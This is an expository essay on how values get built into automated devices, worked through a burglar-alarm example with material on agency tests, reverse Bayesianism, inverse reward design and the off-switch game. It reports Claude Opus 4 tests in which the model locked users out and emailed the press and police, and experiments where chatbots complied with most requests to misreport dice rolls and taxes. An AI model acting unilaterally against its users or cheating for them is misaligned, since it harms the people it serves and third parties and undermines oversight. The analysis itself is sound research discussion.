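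Orseau and colleagues also tried their method in a simple simulated world, where a triangle moved among walls and four coloured balloons. The triangle might be heading for one of the balloons, or it might be following one of about 10¹⁴ rules based on its last move and what was in front of it. Some of its paths were better explained by a goal and others by a rule.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this approach considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe behaves in a way that fits the goal of stopping the water very well. They propose that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. The rock is not an agent under this definition, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

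The main example is a mouse on a row of three squares. It starts in the middle and can go left or right, but because of ice it ends up on the opposite side a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The mouse gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it goes right, and 0.30 if it goes left. If an experimenter starts putting the cheese on the left nine times in ten, and the mouse has enough trials to learn this, it will start going left. It will also change direction if the ice begins to send it to the opposite side most of the time.

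A further experiment separates the mouse's goal from its means of reaching it. The experimenter fixes whether the mouse gets the cheese, regardless of where it ends up. The mouse then has no reason to adjust to changes in the ice, which shows that its position had mattered to it only as a way to get the cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that, under demanding assumptions, a series of such experiments correctly identifies a system's decisions and the goals they serve. For example, few real mice would meet the requirement that every agent choose the best available policy after every change.

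The motion alarm fails this test. If the local police stop answering motion alarms, it still calls them. Kenton and colleagues say a thermostat fails too, because it would not adapt if its heater began to cool the room. But they count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the heater. They reach a similar verdict on many systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The training process adapts to the effects of the program's actions, but the program generally does not adapt once training has ended.

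The two tests therefore give different results when a device adapts only through its designer. Orseau and colleagues' test doesn't depend on how a device came to behave as it does, so Eby's chance-built alarm would score exactly as high as a factory-made one that behaved identically. The device's origin matters a great deal in Kenton and colleagues' test. A maker who learned that the police had stopped responding might add a camera to supply video evidence, so the factory alarm and its maker form an adaptive system. The chance-built alarm has no maker to do this, which puts it in the same position as the rock.

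An AI agent built on a language model is harder to classify. If someone tells it that a command now deletes files instead of copying them, and it changes its plan, it has adapted without retraining, much as a person would. That is some reason to treat it as an agent in its own right, at least where it reliably responds to such information.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticises the test for depending on how the modeller draws the system. The same mouse problem contains an agent if the diagram has separate variables for the mechanisms behind the mouse's behaviour, but not if it leaves them out. The paper's method measures how goal-directed a system is instead of giving a yes or no, which seems to suit thermostats better.

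### When the maker and the owner disagree

Kenton and colleagues treat the creation process as a single thing, but an alarm's behaviour can adapt through its maker, who sells thousands of units, or through its owner, who changes a setting. The maker and the owner may respond to different events, which suggests a way to find out whose values a setting serves. If the factory setting changes when the maker starts to lose customers over missed burglaries, but stays the same when towns raise their fines for false alarms, it serves the maker's interests more than the owners'.

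Suppose that each missed burglary costs the maker 300 in refunds and lost reputation, while a needless call costs it only 2 in customer service. The maker's threshold is then 2 / 302, or about 0.007. The owner, who loses 150 from a needless call, has a threshold of about 0.070. In the earlier example, the probability of a burglary after a trigger was about 0.045, which lies between the two thresholds. The alarm therefore calls the police on the maker's setting, and the owner loses an average of 1.10 a night compared with never calling. The menu might label that setting "recommended", and she would probably not realize that it was based on the maker's costs instead of her own.

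This can happen even when the maker means well. Its engineers may sincerely believe that most customers hate missing a burglary, and many owners would choose a worse threshold themselves. An owner may also be glad to rely on a maker that knows far more about false alarms. But unless the maker tells her how it chose the setting, she can't tell whether it reflects that knowledge or the maker's interests.

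With a language model, the owner may not realize there is a setting at all. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) describes this as implicit value transmission. Language models encode preferences about what counts as a good outcome or a reasonable action, and these come from training and corporate decisions, not from the user's choices. A user who takes a model's answer as neutral information may bring those preferences into her own decision without noticing. If she asks whether a symptom is worth a visit to the doctor, the answer depends partly on how bad it is to waste an appointment compared with missing an illness. This is the same kind of trade-off as the alarm's threshold, but the user can't see it in a menu.

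Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno also worry that when many people consult the same few systems, their decisions may become more alike than their values are. The evidence for this is incomplete. They cite studies that found consistent political and cultural leanings in widely used models, and trials in which models were at least as persuasive as people. But they define AI delegation strictly, as acting on a model's recommendation in a consequential decision with little checking or thought, and they acknowledge that existing studies have not shown it to be widespread. Most of those studies recorded what people intended or reported and did not observe their decisions. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno add that AI advice can improve poor decisions and help people who have no access to an expert, so people are not always worse off when a developer's values influence their decisions.

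A device can also act openly against its user. In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and behaviour in tests, for its model Claude Opus 4. In some tests, the model had evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users, access to a computer's command line, and instructions to take initiative. It frequently responded with drastic steps, such as locking users out of systems or emailing the press and law enforcement.

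It is hard to say that these emails served the user's values, although the instruction to take initiative came from the user's side. Eby would have attributed the values to the maker. Anthropic wrote that such an intervention might be appropriate in principle, but it warned that the model could misfire if given incomplete or misleading information, and it advised users to be careful with such instructions. A company that had designed the model to report people to the authorities would be unlikely to give that advice. The behaviour more likely came from training without Anthropic specifically intending it, so by van de Poel and Kroes's definition the model did not embody a value of reporting wrongdoers, even if it acted like a device that did.

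## Rules, objectives and examples in cases nobody foresaw

Anthropic had probably given Claude Opus 4 no specific plan for the situation in which it emailed the press about its users. Alarms, too, are often in situations that their makers did not specifically plan for.

Suppose four things happen at the owner's house in one year. In January a burglar lifts the back door off its hinges. In April the kitchen catches fire while the family is out, and a firefighter breaks down the front door. In June the owner's daughter loses her key and climbs in through a window. In September somebody flies a small drone in through an open skylight and films the rooms. The owner has never heard of such a machine.

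The owner foresaw none of these cases, but for different reasons. She had never imagined anyone removing the hinges, but she bought the alarm to deal with burglars, so the man who did it is a new instance of a type she had considered. She didn't think of the firefighter or her daughter when she chose her settings, although she knew that kitchens catch fire and that her daughter loses keys, and could have answered at once if the installer had asked about either. She therefore left two known possibilities out of her small world, the simplified problem she had planned for.

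Nobody could have asked her about the drone without first explaining what it was. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) distinguishes a lack of information, where a person doesn't know which state of the world is the true one, from a lack of conception, where she doesn't know that a certain state is possible at all.

These failures also have different remedies. A better camera will recognise more kinds of burglar. A long questionnaire from the maker, or a fortnight's trial with the police number switched off, would probably have revealed the problem with the daughter and perhaps the one with the firefighter. The owner could not have listed drones herself, but the maker's engineers may well have known about them, and can make up for what she could not foresee if they use that knowledge.

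### When the list of possibilities grows

In standard Bayesian reasoning, a person starts with a complete list of possibilities, and new information can remove some but not add any. The economists Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, built a model in which the list can grow. One of their examples is Columbus, who could plan for shipwreck, turning back or reaching India, but not for finding a continent he didn't know existed.

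They construct the list of states from the acts a person can take and the consequences she can imagine. Each state assigns one consequence to each act. If the owner can arm the alarm or leave it off, and can imagine the house robbed or not robbed, there are four states: a robbery either way, a robbery only with the alarm off, a robbery only with it on, and no robbery either way. With m acts and n consequences, there are nᵐ states. If she learns of a third consequence, such as strangers filming her house without entering it, the number of states rises from 2² = 4 to 3² = 9. If she discovers a third act instead, such as buying a guard dog, there are 2³ = 8 states, because each old state splits in two according to whether the house would be robbed with the dog there.

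Karni and Vierø then ask how she should redistribute her probabilities. They assume that the discovery leaves her preferences unchanged where only the old possibilities are at stake. From this and the usual axioms of expected utility, they prove that the odds between any two old states stay the same. After the discovery of a new consequence, if p is the old probability, p* the new one, and s and t are old states to which she gave some probability, then

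p*(s) / p*(t) = p(s) / p(t)

If she assigns the new states a total probability of δ, she multiplies each old state's probability by 1 − δ. The name "reverse Bayesianism" fits because deleting the new states and applying Bayes' rule would restore her original probabilities.

In the earlier example, a trigger meant a burglary with probability 0.045 and a false alarm with probability 0.955. Suppose the owner hears about drones and, because the boy next door has one, decides that they cause a fifth of the triggers in her hall. The probability of a burglary falls to 0.036 and that of the old kinds of false alarm to 0.764, in the same ratio as before. If a justified call is worth 2,000 and a needless one costs 50, calling after a trigger is now worth 0.036 × 2,000 − 0.764 × 50 = 33.8, plus a fifth of the value to her of a call about a drone. She should still want the call unless a call about a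 drone would cost her more than 169.

Her old beliefs and values supply most of that calculation, but not the probability of a drone or the value of calling the police about one. Karni and Vierø show that her utilities for the old consequences carry over to the longer list, but she has to form a new one for being filmed. They acknowledge that their theory doesn't predict the probability of the new events, but consider this no worse than ordinary Bayesian theory, which doesn't explain where a person's first probabilities should come from. That is a fair defence of the theory, but it doesn't help an owner who has left the decision to a machine.

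Chakravarty and colleagues remove some of the uncertainty by adding the assumption that the outcome of one act is statistically independent of the outcome of any other. The probabilities of each act's new outcomes then determine all the other probabilities, but somebody still has to supply them. The assumption also suits alarms badly, because whether a siren would save the silver and whether a call to the police would save it both depend on the same burglar.

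The rule about odds also has critics. If the owner learns that drones exist and that thieves use them to look for valuables, a burglary should seem more likely relative to a prowling cat, but the rule keeps the old odds. The rule seems reasonable only when the new possibility doesn't affect how likely the old ones are relative to each other. Karni later developed a more general version with Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020), in which a discovery can also rule out something the person had thought possible. For example, a householder who first hears of pine martens may rule out squirrels as the cause of noises in the attic.

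Karni and Vierø also consider possibilities that a person can describe but has dismissed. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the bowls. The doctors knew about standing water and about fever, but didn't believe that one could lead to the other. Asking them about the possibility in advance would have achieved nothing. An owner who is certain that nobody could fit through the bathroom window has dismissed a possibility in the same way.

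Steele and Stefánsson (2021) point out in *Beyond Uncertainty* that people learn where to expect discoveries, even though the discoveries themselves come as surprises. Someone who has just moved to a new country might sensibly give an alarm less freedom than she would at home. Once she hears about drones, she can revise her beliefs and change the settings. The alarm cannot do this by itself at night, so its response to the drone depends on which features the drone shares with the things its maker or owner had in mind.

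### A fixed rule

The simplest way to build the owner's values into an alarm is to give it a rule such as "call the police on any movement". The alarm then calls the police when a burglar breaks in, as the owner wants. But it also calls them when a firefighter enters, which helps no one, and it sends an officer to question her daughter when she climbs in through a window.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed this sort of failure in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958). A rule that forbids vehicles in a park plainly applies to a car, but it is unclear whether it applies to a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart thought that general words have a core of settled cases and a surrounding "penumbra" where somebody has to decide. Lon Fuller replied the same year that a rule's purpose matters even in the core. His example was a working army truck that local patriots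 want to put on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is undoubtedly a vehicle, but it is not obvious that the rule should keep it out.

An alarm's maker can remove the penumbra of doubtful cases by using a word that a sensor can measure, such as "movement", because the number of changed pixels either exceeds the setting or doesn't. All the mistakes then resemble Fuller's truck, since the firefighter and the daughter are certainly moving but the owner still doesn't want the call. A rule about "intruders" is much closer to her purpose, but somebody has to decide who counts as one. The maker will probably do this by writing a test that a computer can carry out, which the owner will not see.

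She can add exceptions, but each one creates new doubtful cases. If the alarm waits thirty seconds for a code, the daughter can prevent the call, provided she remembers the code. If the alarm never calls while the smoke detector is sounding, a burglar could prevent the call by setting off the detector with a cigarette lighter.

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart added that lawmakers' aims are also incomplete. They don't consider whether a child's pleasure is worth some loss of quiet in the park until somebody turns up with an electric toy car. The owner is in the same position if her daughter climbs in at two in the morning with a young man her family has never met. The owner wants to keep strangers out and to let her daughter come home, but she has never had to weigh one against the other, so she has made no decision about this case for a rule to carry out.

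Fixed rules do have the advantage that the owner can predict what the device will do. After the police visit, she will know exactly why the alarm called them and which rule to change.

### An objective

The owner could instead give the device an objective and let it work out how to achieve it. For an alarm, "minimise loss from burglary" seems sensible, and it covers the man with the hinges, whose method she had not foreseen.

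But the objective doesn't penalize needless calls, which lowers the threshold for calling to zero. The device should then call whenever there is any chance that a call will prevent a loss. It calls about the firefighter and the daughter, but also on quiet nights when nothing has moved, a policy that left the owner about 48 a night worse off by her own values.

Restoring the penalty for needless calls fixes this, and the device will leave the daughter alone if the camera can recognise her. Suppose the maker then connects the device to the door locks. Its objective includes losses from burglary but not fire damage. A locked door keeps thieves out even while the kitchen is burning, and a house that burns down can't be burgled again, so the device best meets its objective by keeping the firefighter outside.

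In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned that the owner of a bottle factory who programs it for maximum output may go bankrupt with a warehouse full of bottles nobody will buy before he learns that he should have stopped months earlier. Wiener was particularly concerned about machines that act too fast for people to interfere, and he thought people had better be sure that the purpose they put into such a machine is the one they really want.

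Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) describes an extreme case, an "Outcome Pump" that makes whatever its user specifies come true by any physically possible route. The user's mother is trapped in a burning building, and he asks for her to be far from its centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body clear of it. He could also ask for her to be alive, but she might then survive with terrible injuries. Each correction rules out one bad result and leaves others, because what he wants for his mother involves nearly everything else he cares about. Yudkowsky concluded that no short wish is safe with a machine that powerful.

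Most devices choose from a much smaller range of acts. An alarm that can only telephone has few ways of meeting its objective badly, and the danger grew when it got control of the locks. A modern language model, unlike the Outcome Pump, also usually interprets "get my mother out" to mean alive and unhurt, so the parable is less convincing as a prediction that machines will misinterpret people. It is still a good argument about objectives, because a device's information about its owner's wishes makes no difference unless its design or training directs it to act on them.

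Less powerful systems have the same fault in a milder form. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) describes a hypothetical case in which a man builds a recommendation system for a social network and tells it to maximise the time people spend on it. To his dismay, the system also makes users more politically polarised. He had always cared about polarisation, but left it out of the goal.

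### Labelled examples

An owner who can't define a burglar can still recognise one, so she might give the device short labelled films and let it learn from them when to call. Suppose she supplies a thousand. In half, family members come in with their keys, and she labels these "don't call". In the other half, actors playing burglars force a door, and she labels these "call".

To keep the numbers small, suppose the software records only three facts about each visitor: whether it recognizes the face, whether the visitor used a key, and whether the visitor is in uniform. These facts can combine in 2³ = 8 ways. A rule specifies whether to call the police for each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The thousand films show only two of the eight combinations, so 2⁶ = 64 rules agree with every label the owner gave. Half of these rules would call the police about the firefighter, and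 an overlapping half would call about the daughter. Only 16 would call about neither. Ten thousand more films of the same two combinations would not rule out any of the 64.

The software has to choose one rule, and learning programs commonly favour simple ones. Two of the 64 rules depend on a single fact: call if the face is unknown, and call if the visitor didn't use a key. Both fit the films, and both report the firefighter. The owner would prefer to both a rule that calls if the face is unknown and there is no uniform, but it depends on two facts, so a program that favours simple rules is less likely to choose it. One film of a firefighter labelled "don't call" would eliminate both simple rules, but she would have to think of firefighters to include it. If she doesn't, the maker's learning program determines whether the device reports them.

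Real cameras record far more than three facts, and software can rely on some that nobody meant it to use. Korinek and Balwit describe a man who wants to screen job applicants without racial bias and removes race from the training data. The system still learns the bias from names, addresses and schools, which correlate with race.

The devices behave as follows, assuming that the one with the objective puts no cost on needless calls:

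| What comes in | Rule: call on movement | Objective: minimise loss from burglary | Learned from examples: call if the face is unknown | Learned from examples: call if there is no key | What the owner wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burglar | Calls | Calls | Calls | Calls | A call |
| Firefighter | Calls | Calls | Calls | Calls | No police, but a message to her |
| Daughter at the window | Calls | Calls | No call | Calls | No call |
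| Drone | Calls | Calls | No call | Calls | Undecided |

All four alarms respond correctly to the burglar, so an owner who tested them only on burglars could not tell them apart. The alarm that learned about faces ignores the drone, which has no face, while the one that learned about keys reports it. The owner has no opinion about drones that either alarm could follow.

### Why owners leave gaps

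She could avoid all these mistakes by having the device ask her before it did anything, but then it couldn't help her while she slept. Korinek and Balwit argue that people delegate because the other party has more ability, better knowledge or more time. The other party needs some freedom to use these advantages, but that freedom does harm when the other party's goals differ from the owner's. Korinek and Balwit trace the need for discretion back to Max Weber in 1922, and think economists have tended to neglect it.

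How much freedom to give the device depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose the owner lets the alarm skip a call when it detects a firefighter's uniform. If the uniform is genuine, she avoids a needless call and saves 50. If a burglar is wearing it, she loses a justified call worth 2,000. The permission is worth giving only if more than about 97.6% of such uniforms (2,000 in 2,050) are genuine. She could accept much less reliable judgment if the alarm were deciding only whether to ring her sister.

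Employers face a similar problem with contracts. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield compare an employment contract with the goal a designer gives a machine. Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't specify what each party must do in every circumstance. Nearly all contracts are incomplete because people can't foresee everything, writing more clauses takes time and money, and a court couldn't check some of the things the parties would like to include.

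Contracts still work reasonably well because the law fills their gaps with implied terms, and custom supplies many more. If the owner hires a house-sitter and tells her to call the police when anyone breaks in, she will not report the firefighter, and no court would hold her in breach of contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room where a vase stands in the way. A human worker would walk round the vase without being told to, but a robot guided only by its reward would knock it over. They propose that researchers build machines that can find and apply implied terms as people do.

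They also draw on the economics of incentives. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that if an employer can measure only part of a job, strongly rewarding that part draws effort away from the rest, and a fixed wage may work better. Similarly, a device that pursues a partial objective with all its power may neglect whatever the objective leaves out.

A house-sitter fills the gaps partly because she would be ashamed not to, and partly because the owner could sue her. Wages and lawsuits don't motivate a machine, so its maker has to build in whatever will make it respect the implied terms. Unlike the box-carrying robot, language models learn from an enormous amount of writing about how people expect one another to behave, so they can often work out what an instruction left unsaid. But they still make mistakes of context. For example, Korinek and Balwit imagine a man getting ready for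 a party who tells his phone to "call Jon". The phone calls his boss at eleven at night instead of his brother, who is in the contact list as Jonathan.

These owners left gaps because they couldn't or didn't think of everything. An owner may also leave a gap deliberately because she would rather not say what she wants the device to do in that case.

### Dice, money and vague instructions

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues investigated such gaps in 13 experiments, published in *Nature* as *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). They began with a task that psychologists and economists have used for years to measure cheating. A participant sees ten rolls of a die on a screen and reports each result. She earns one US cent for each 1 she reports, two for each 2, and so on up to six. Everyone in the first experiments saw the same ten rolls, which added up to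 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

In the first study, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or had a machine do it. Those who used a machine instructed it in one of three ways, which correspond closely to the three ways of building values into an alarm. Some wrote a rule by stating which number the machine should report for each of the six possible rolls. Some chose one of three sets of example reports for training it. One set was honest, one cheated sometimes, and one reported only sixes. Others gave it an objective by turning a dial with seven settings, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". A second study of 801 people made delegation optional, and about half of those who had the option took it. The results were very similar:

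| How the participant reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls herself | About 95% |
| Gave the machine a rule | About 75% |
| Chose training examples | About 50% |
| Set an objective on the dial | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues explain this by the moral discomfort of cheating. Someone who writes "if the die shows 1, report 6" can see that she is asking for a lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can tell herself that the machine chose how to earn the money. The programs behind the dial and the rules were very simple, so the effect didn't require a sophisticated machine.

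The 15% figure should be interpreted with caution because only the dial's extreme setting, "maximize accuracy", counted as honest. A participant choosing at random would have picked that setting about 14% of the time (one in seven), so part of the difference between the dial and the other methods may come from the scoring. However, the main findings also held when the researchers compared the size of the reported rolls, and when they relabelled the dial to refer only to how much the machine should prioritise profit.

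The result for rules also fits the explanation poorly. Writing a rule to misreport a roll is as explicit as misreporting it oneself, yet about a quarter of those who wrote rules cheated, compared with about 5% of those who reported the rolls themselves. The researchers had not expected this. Delegating the task seems to have made cheating easier even when the instruction was explicit.

In the third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, once for a human agent and once for a chatbot. Some of the instructions were very indirect. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes one participant who told the agent to do what it thought was right, but added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

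The writers said about 25% of their instructions asked for some dishonesty, roughly the same share as with rules and far lower than with the dial. Independent readers put the share at 40%, mainly because they found more requests for partial cheating than the writers acknowledged. There was no clear evidence that people asked chatbots to cheat more than they asked other people to.

The human and machine agents differed much more. Another 975 people received the instructions and could earn up to 50 cents by reporting what the writer had hoped for. When the instruction asked for full cheating, these people complied only about 40% of the time, and many reported honestly instead, while the chatbots complied about 95% of the time. In a separate test of four language models, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of such requests and Llama 3.3 with 79%. Both people and machines nearly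 always followed requests for honesty.

A fourth study replaced the dice with tax. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, 35% of which would go to the Red Cross as a tax. They intended a chatbot to declare slightly less on average than a human agent, 82.9% of their income compared with 85.0%. When participants wanted to declare nothing, 61% of machine agents and 26% of human agents complied, according to the working-paper version by Köbis and colleagues. The same share of each, 35%, refused outright and declared the full income. The other 39% of human agents compromised by declaring part of it, compared with only 4% of machine agents.

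Instructions in ordinary language can be as vague as people like, yet they produced about as much cheating as exact rules did, so these experiments don't show that vague instructions in general make people dishonest. The dial and the example sets may have led to more cheating because participants could choose a ready-made dishonest option without putting it into words. The sums of money were also tiny. All four language models date from 2023 or 2024, so later models may comply at different rates.

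The participants knew all six possible rolls and what each would pay, so the experiments did not test how machines handle unforeseen cases. They do make it harder to judge an owner's values from her instructions. If a device cheats on her behalf after a vague instruction, she may not have considered that it might cheat, or she may have hoped it would. In a supplementary study, participants chose agents based on their past reports and preferred dishonest agents.

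Köbis and colleagues recommend that designers avoid controls that make it easy for people to claim they didn't know how the machine would interpret them. They also suggest always giving people the option of doing the task themselves, which 74% of participants in the third and fourth studies said they would prefer in future.

The researchers also tried adding warnings to the models' instructions. A general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity had little effect in the dice task, except on GPT-4. The most effective warning came at the end of the participant's own message and forbade the model to misreport die rolls. A maker can write such a specific prohibition only for misconduct that someone has already thought of.

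## Devices that estimate what the owner wants, or ask her

Suppose an owner's note tells her house-sitter to report anyone who breaks in. If the house-sitter doesn't report a firefighter who broke in, she is using the note as evidence of what the owner wants. A device could treat its instructions, objective or settings the same way, and ask the owner when that evidence is too weak.

### What the device could estimate

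"What the owner wants" can mean several things. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six things that an AI system could follow: a person's instructions, her expressed intentions, her revealed preferences, her informed preferences, her interests, and values. If an ordinary burglar breaks in, following any of the six would lead the alarm to call the police. They would lead to different decisions if the owner's dishonest cousin, whose photograph is on the alarm's list of familiar faces, lets himself in one night to search her desk.

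Her instructions are to ignore familiar faces, so an alarm that follows them stays quiet. Gabriel objects to relying on instructions by citing King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. An alarm that follows her intention calls, because she meant to stop thieves and loaded the cousin's photograph only because he often visits. But intentions can be misinformed or harmful, and a device that acts quickly may face choices about which its owner has formed no intention.

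Revealed preferences are those that a person's behaviour shows. Money has gone missing after two of the cousin's visits and the owner has done nothing about it, which suggests that she wouldn't want the police called. But she may not have noticed the loss, or she may be afraid of him. Gabriel notes that many sets of preferences can explain any observed behaviour, and that people reveal preferences only in the choices they face. The second limit is serious for an alarm, because emergencies are rare and most owners have never had to decide what to do about a thief in the house.

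Informed preferences are what the owner would want if she were rational and knew the facts. If she knew that the cousin was looking for her mother's ring, she might want the police called after all. A device that followed her informed preferences would be estimating a choice that nobody has observed. Her interests are what is best for her, whatever she prefers, and calling the police might be in her interest even if she would forgive him anything. Gabriel points out that a person isn't always entitled to what is in her interest, since theft can be in someone's interest.

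Gabriel uses "values" to mean what the owner or her society thinks the device morally ought to do, which is narrower than everything she cares about. For example, if she believes relatives deserve a warning before anyone involves the police, the alarm should send her a message. Gabriel favours moral principles as the goal because they can combine the owner's directions with limits that protect other people, though somebody then has to choose the principles.

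### The objective as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for estimating what a designer intended from the objective she wrote. In the paper's example, an engineer builds a robot that has to reach a target. She expects it to encounter dirt paths and grass, so she rewards it for arriving quickly and penalises it for crossing grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her objective includes no penalty for it. A robot that follows the objective literally will drive through lava if that is the shortest route.

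The situations Alice had in mind contained no lava, so an objective with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour there as the one she wrote. Her choice of objective is therefore no evidence that she doesn't mind lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume more generally that a designer is likely to write an objective to the extent that it leads to good behaviour, by her true standards, in the situations she designed it for.

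Let w̃ be the objective she wrote, w a candidate for the one she really has, and M̃ the situations she had in mind. Each objective is a list of weights, one for each feature that matters, such as the number of grass squares the robot crosses. Let φ̃ be the average amount of each feature that the robot would meet if it pursued w̃ in M̃. The probability that w is the true objective is then

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

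P(w) is the probability of the candidate w before considering the objective the designer wrote. The product w·φ̃ measures how well the robot would have done in M̃, as scored by w. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every objective she could have written, so a candidate becomes more probable only if her actual choice scores better under it than the alternatives would have. β measures how good she is at writing objectives. If β is zero, the objective she wrote gives no evidence about what she wants.

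The robot would have met no lava in M̃ under any objective. The weight on lava therefore doesn't affect w·φ̃ or Z(w), so the robot's probabilities for that weight are the same as before Alice wrote anything.

A robot that is uncertain about its objective can still take risks. Suppose a route across one lava square takes three steps and a detour takes seven, each step costs 1, and the weight on lava is equally likely to be −10, 0 or +10. The average weight is zero, so a robot that maximises its expected score crosses the lava, because it expects −3 that way and −7 by the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot draw a sample of plausible objectives and choose the route with the highest worst-case score across the sample. The worst score is −13 for the lava route and −7 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour.

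In simulated tests on maps with 5% lava, robots using this method entered lava less often than robots that took the objective literally. The method also helped when no feature identified lava and the robot had only 50 raw measurements of each square. Both kinds of robot did worse when software first classified every square as dirt, grass or target. The classifications made the method's inference harder, because the behaviour it used as evidence no longer depended directly on the raw measurements. The literal robot did worse because the software could misclassify lava as a target. Similarly, an alarm whose software classifies everything in the hall as a person, a pet or a coat could misclassify a drone.

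Another test used two sensors whose readings always matched during design but differed on lava. The robot using the method went to a target where the readings matched. In the owner's thousand training films, a familiar face and a key likewise always went together. A device that reasoned like this robot would treat "unknown face" and "no key" as equally good guesses at what worried her. When her daughter climbed through the window, with a known face and no key, the device could detect that the films had not shown which of the two worried her.

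For an alarm, though, it isn't obvious whether calling or staying silent is more cautious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe that a risk-averse robot may act differently depending on the reference point from which its scores are measured. Suppose a call about a drone could be worth 500, 0 or −500 more than silence. If silence counts as zero, the worst result of calling is −500, so a risk-averse alarm stays quiet. If calling counts as zero, the worst result of silence is −500, so the alarm calls. The maker has to choose the reference point, and that choice determines whether the alarm calls about drones.

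The method also assumes a lot about the designer. According to *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the device must know which objectives she could have chosen and how it would have behaved under each. She must have chosen one that works nearly as well as possible in the design situations. Her true objective must be among the candidates, or close to one of them, and her mistakes must be random. If a maker's engineers always underestimate how much people dislike needless calls, the device will treat that error as a preference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left such systematic errors to later work.

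The designer of a household alarm is usually the manufacturer, so the method would recover the manufacturer's intentions, including any concern about refunds and reputation. To learn what the owner wants, the device would have to use her settings as evidence. M̃ would then be the situations she pictured when choosing them, which might include only a burglar and her cat.

A device that avoids everything unfamiliar also misses good things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava, and they expect the main remedy to be asking the designer follow-up questions.

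### When asking is worth it

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues analyse a robot that tries to do what is best for a person without knowing exactly what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait for her to allow the act or switch it off. Let U be the value of the act to her, with switching off worth zero.

If the robot acts at once, it achieves E[U], the average of U over everything it considers possible. If it switches itself off, it achieves zero. The best it can do alone is therefore max(E[U], 0). If it waits, and she knows U and chooses rationally, the act goes ahead only when U is positive, which is worth E[max(U, 0)] on average. If asking has a cost k, it is worth asking when

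E[max(U, 0)] − k > max(E[U], 0)

When asking is free, the left side is at least as large as the right, for the same reason that a free taste of the grapes couldn't leave Savage's shopper worse off. The two sides are equal only if the robot is already sure whether the act is good or bad.

After a trigger in the earlier example, U is 2,000 with probability 0.045 and −50 with probability 0.955, so calling at once is worth 90 − 47.75 = 42.25. If the owner decides, she allows the justified calls and cancels the rest, which is worth 90. Asking her therefore adds up to 47.75, the expected loss from the needless calls she would cancel. For an owner who loses 150 from a needless call, the alarm would do best to stay quiet if it couldn't ask, so asking adds the full 90.

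Free and perfect answers would raise the value of the first owner's alarm from 0.90 to 1.90 a night. The higher value is about $57 a month, enough to cover the monitoring fee. Without the questions, the alarm is worth less than the fee.

She gets this benefit only if she answers in time. If waiting for her reduces the value of a justified call by more than about 1,060, just over half, asking her is worse than calling at once. If she sleeps through the question and her silence is no evidence either way, the alarm should call, because a call at once is still worth 42.

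She must also be able to tell whether the call is justified. The off-switch game assumes that the person knows U, but an owner in a cottage two hundred miles away can't see who is in her hall and knows only whom she was expecting. If knowing that lets her explain a third of the false triggers, asking is worth about 16. A live picture from the camera would therefore be worth more to her than a text message.

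Whether the device asks also depends on its own estimate. If its software wrongly puts the probability of a burglary at 0.999, it will calculate that asking is worth 0.001 × 50 = 0.05, and won't ask if a question costs 1. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a related conclusion for a machine that learns people's preferences from what they communicate. If the person isn't fully rational, the machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain, so the paper warns against learning methods that don't represent uncertainty.

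Too much uncertainty also makes a device less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. A robot that was more uncertain than the evidence justified deferred more readily but produced less value, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

### An owner who makes mistakes

If she may answer wrongly, let π(U) be the probability that she allows an act worth U. Before any cost of asking, the benefit becomes

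E[π(U) U] − max(E[U], 0)

If the alarm's owner gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, whether or not there is a burglar, asking her is worth about 34 instead of 48. The benefit disappears when her error rate reaches about 35%. If she answered by tossing a coin, asking would leave her about 21 worse off than calling immediately would.

Some mistakes matter more than others. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a person who errs mainly when little is at stake:

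π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/b))

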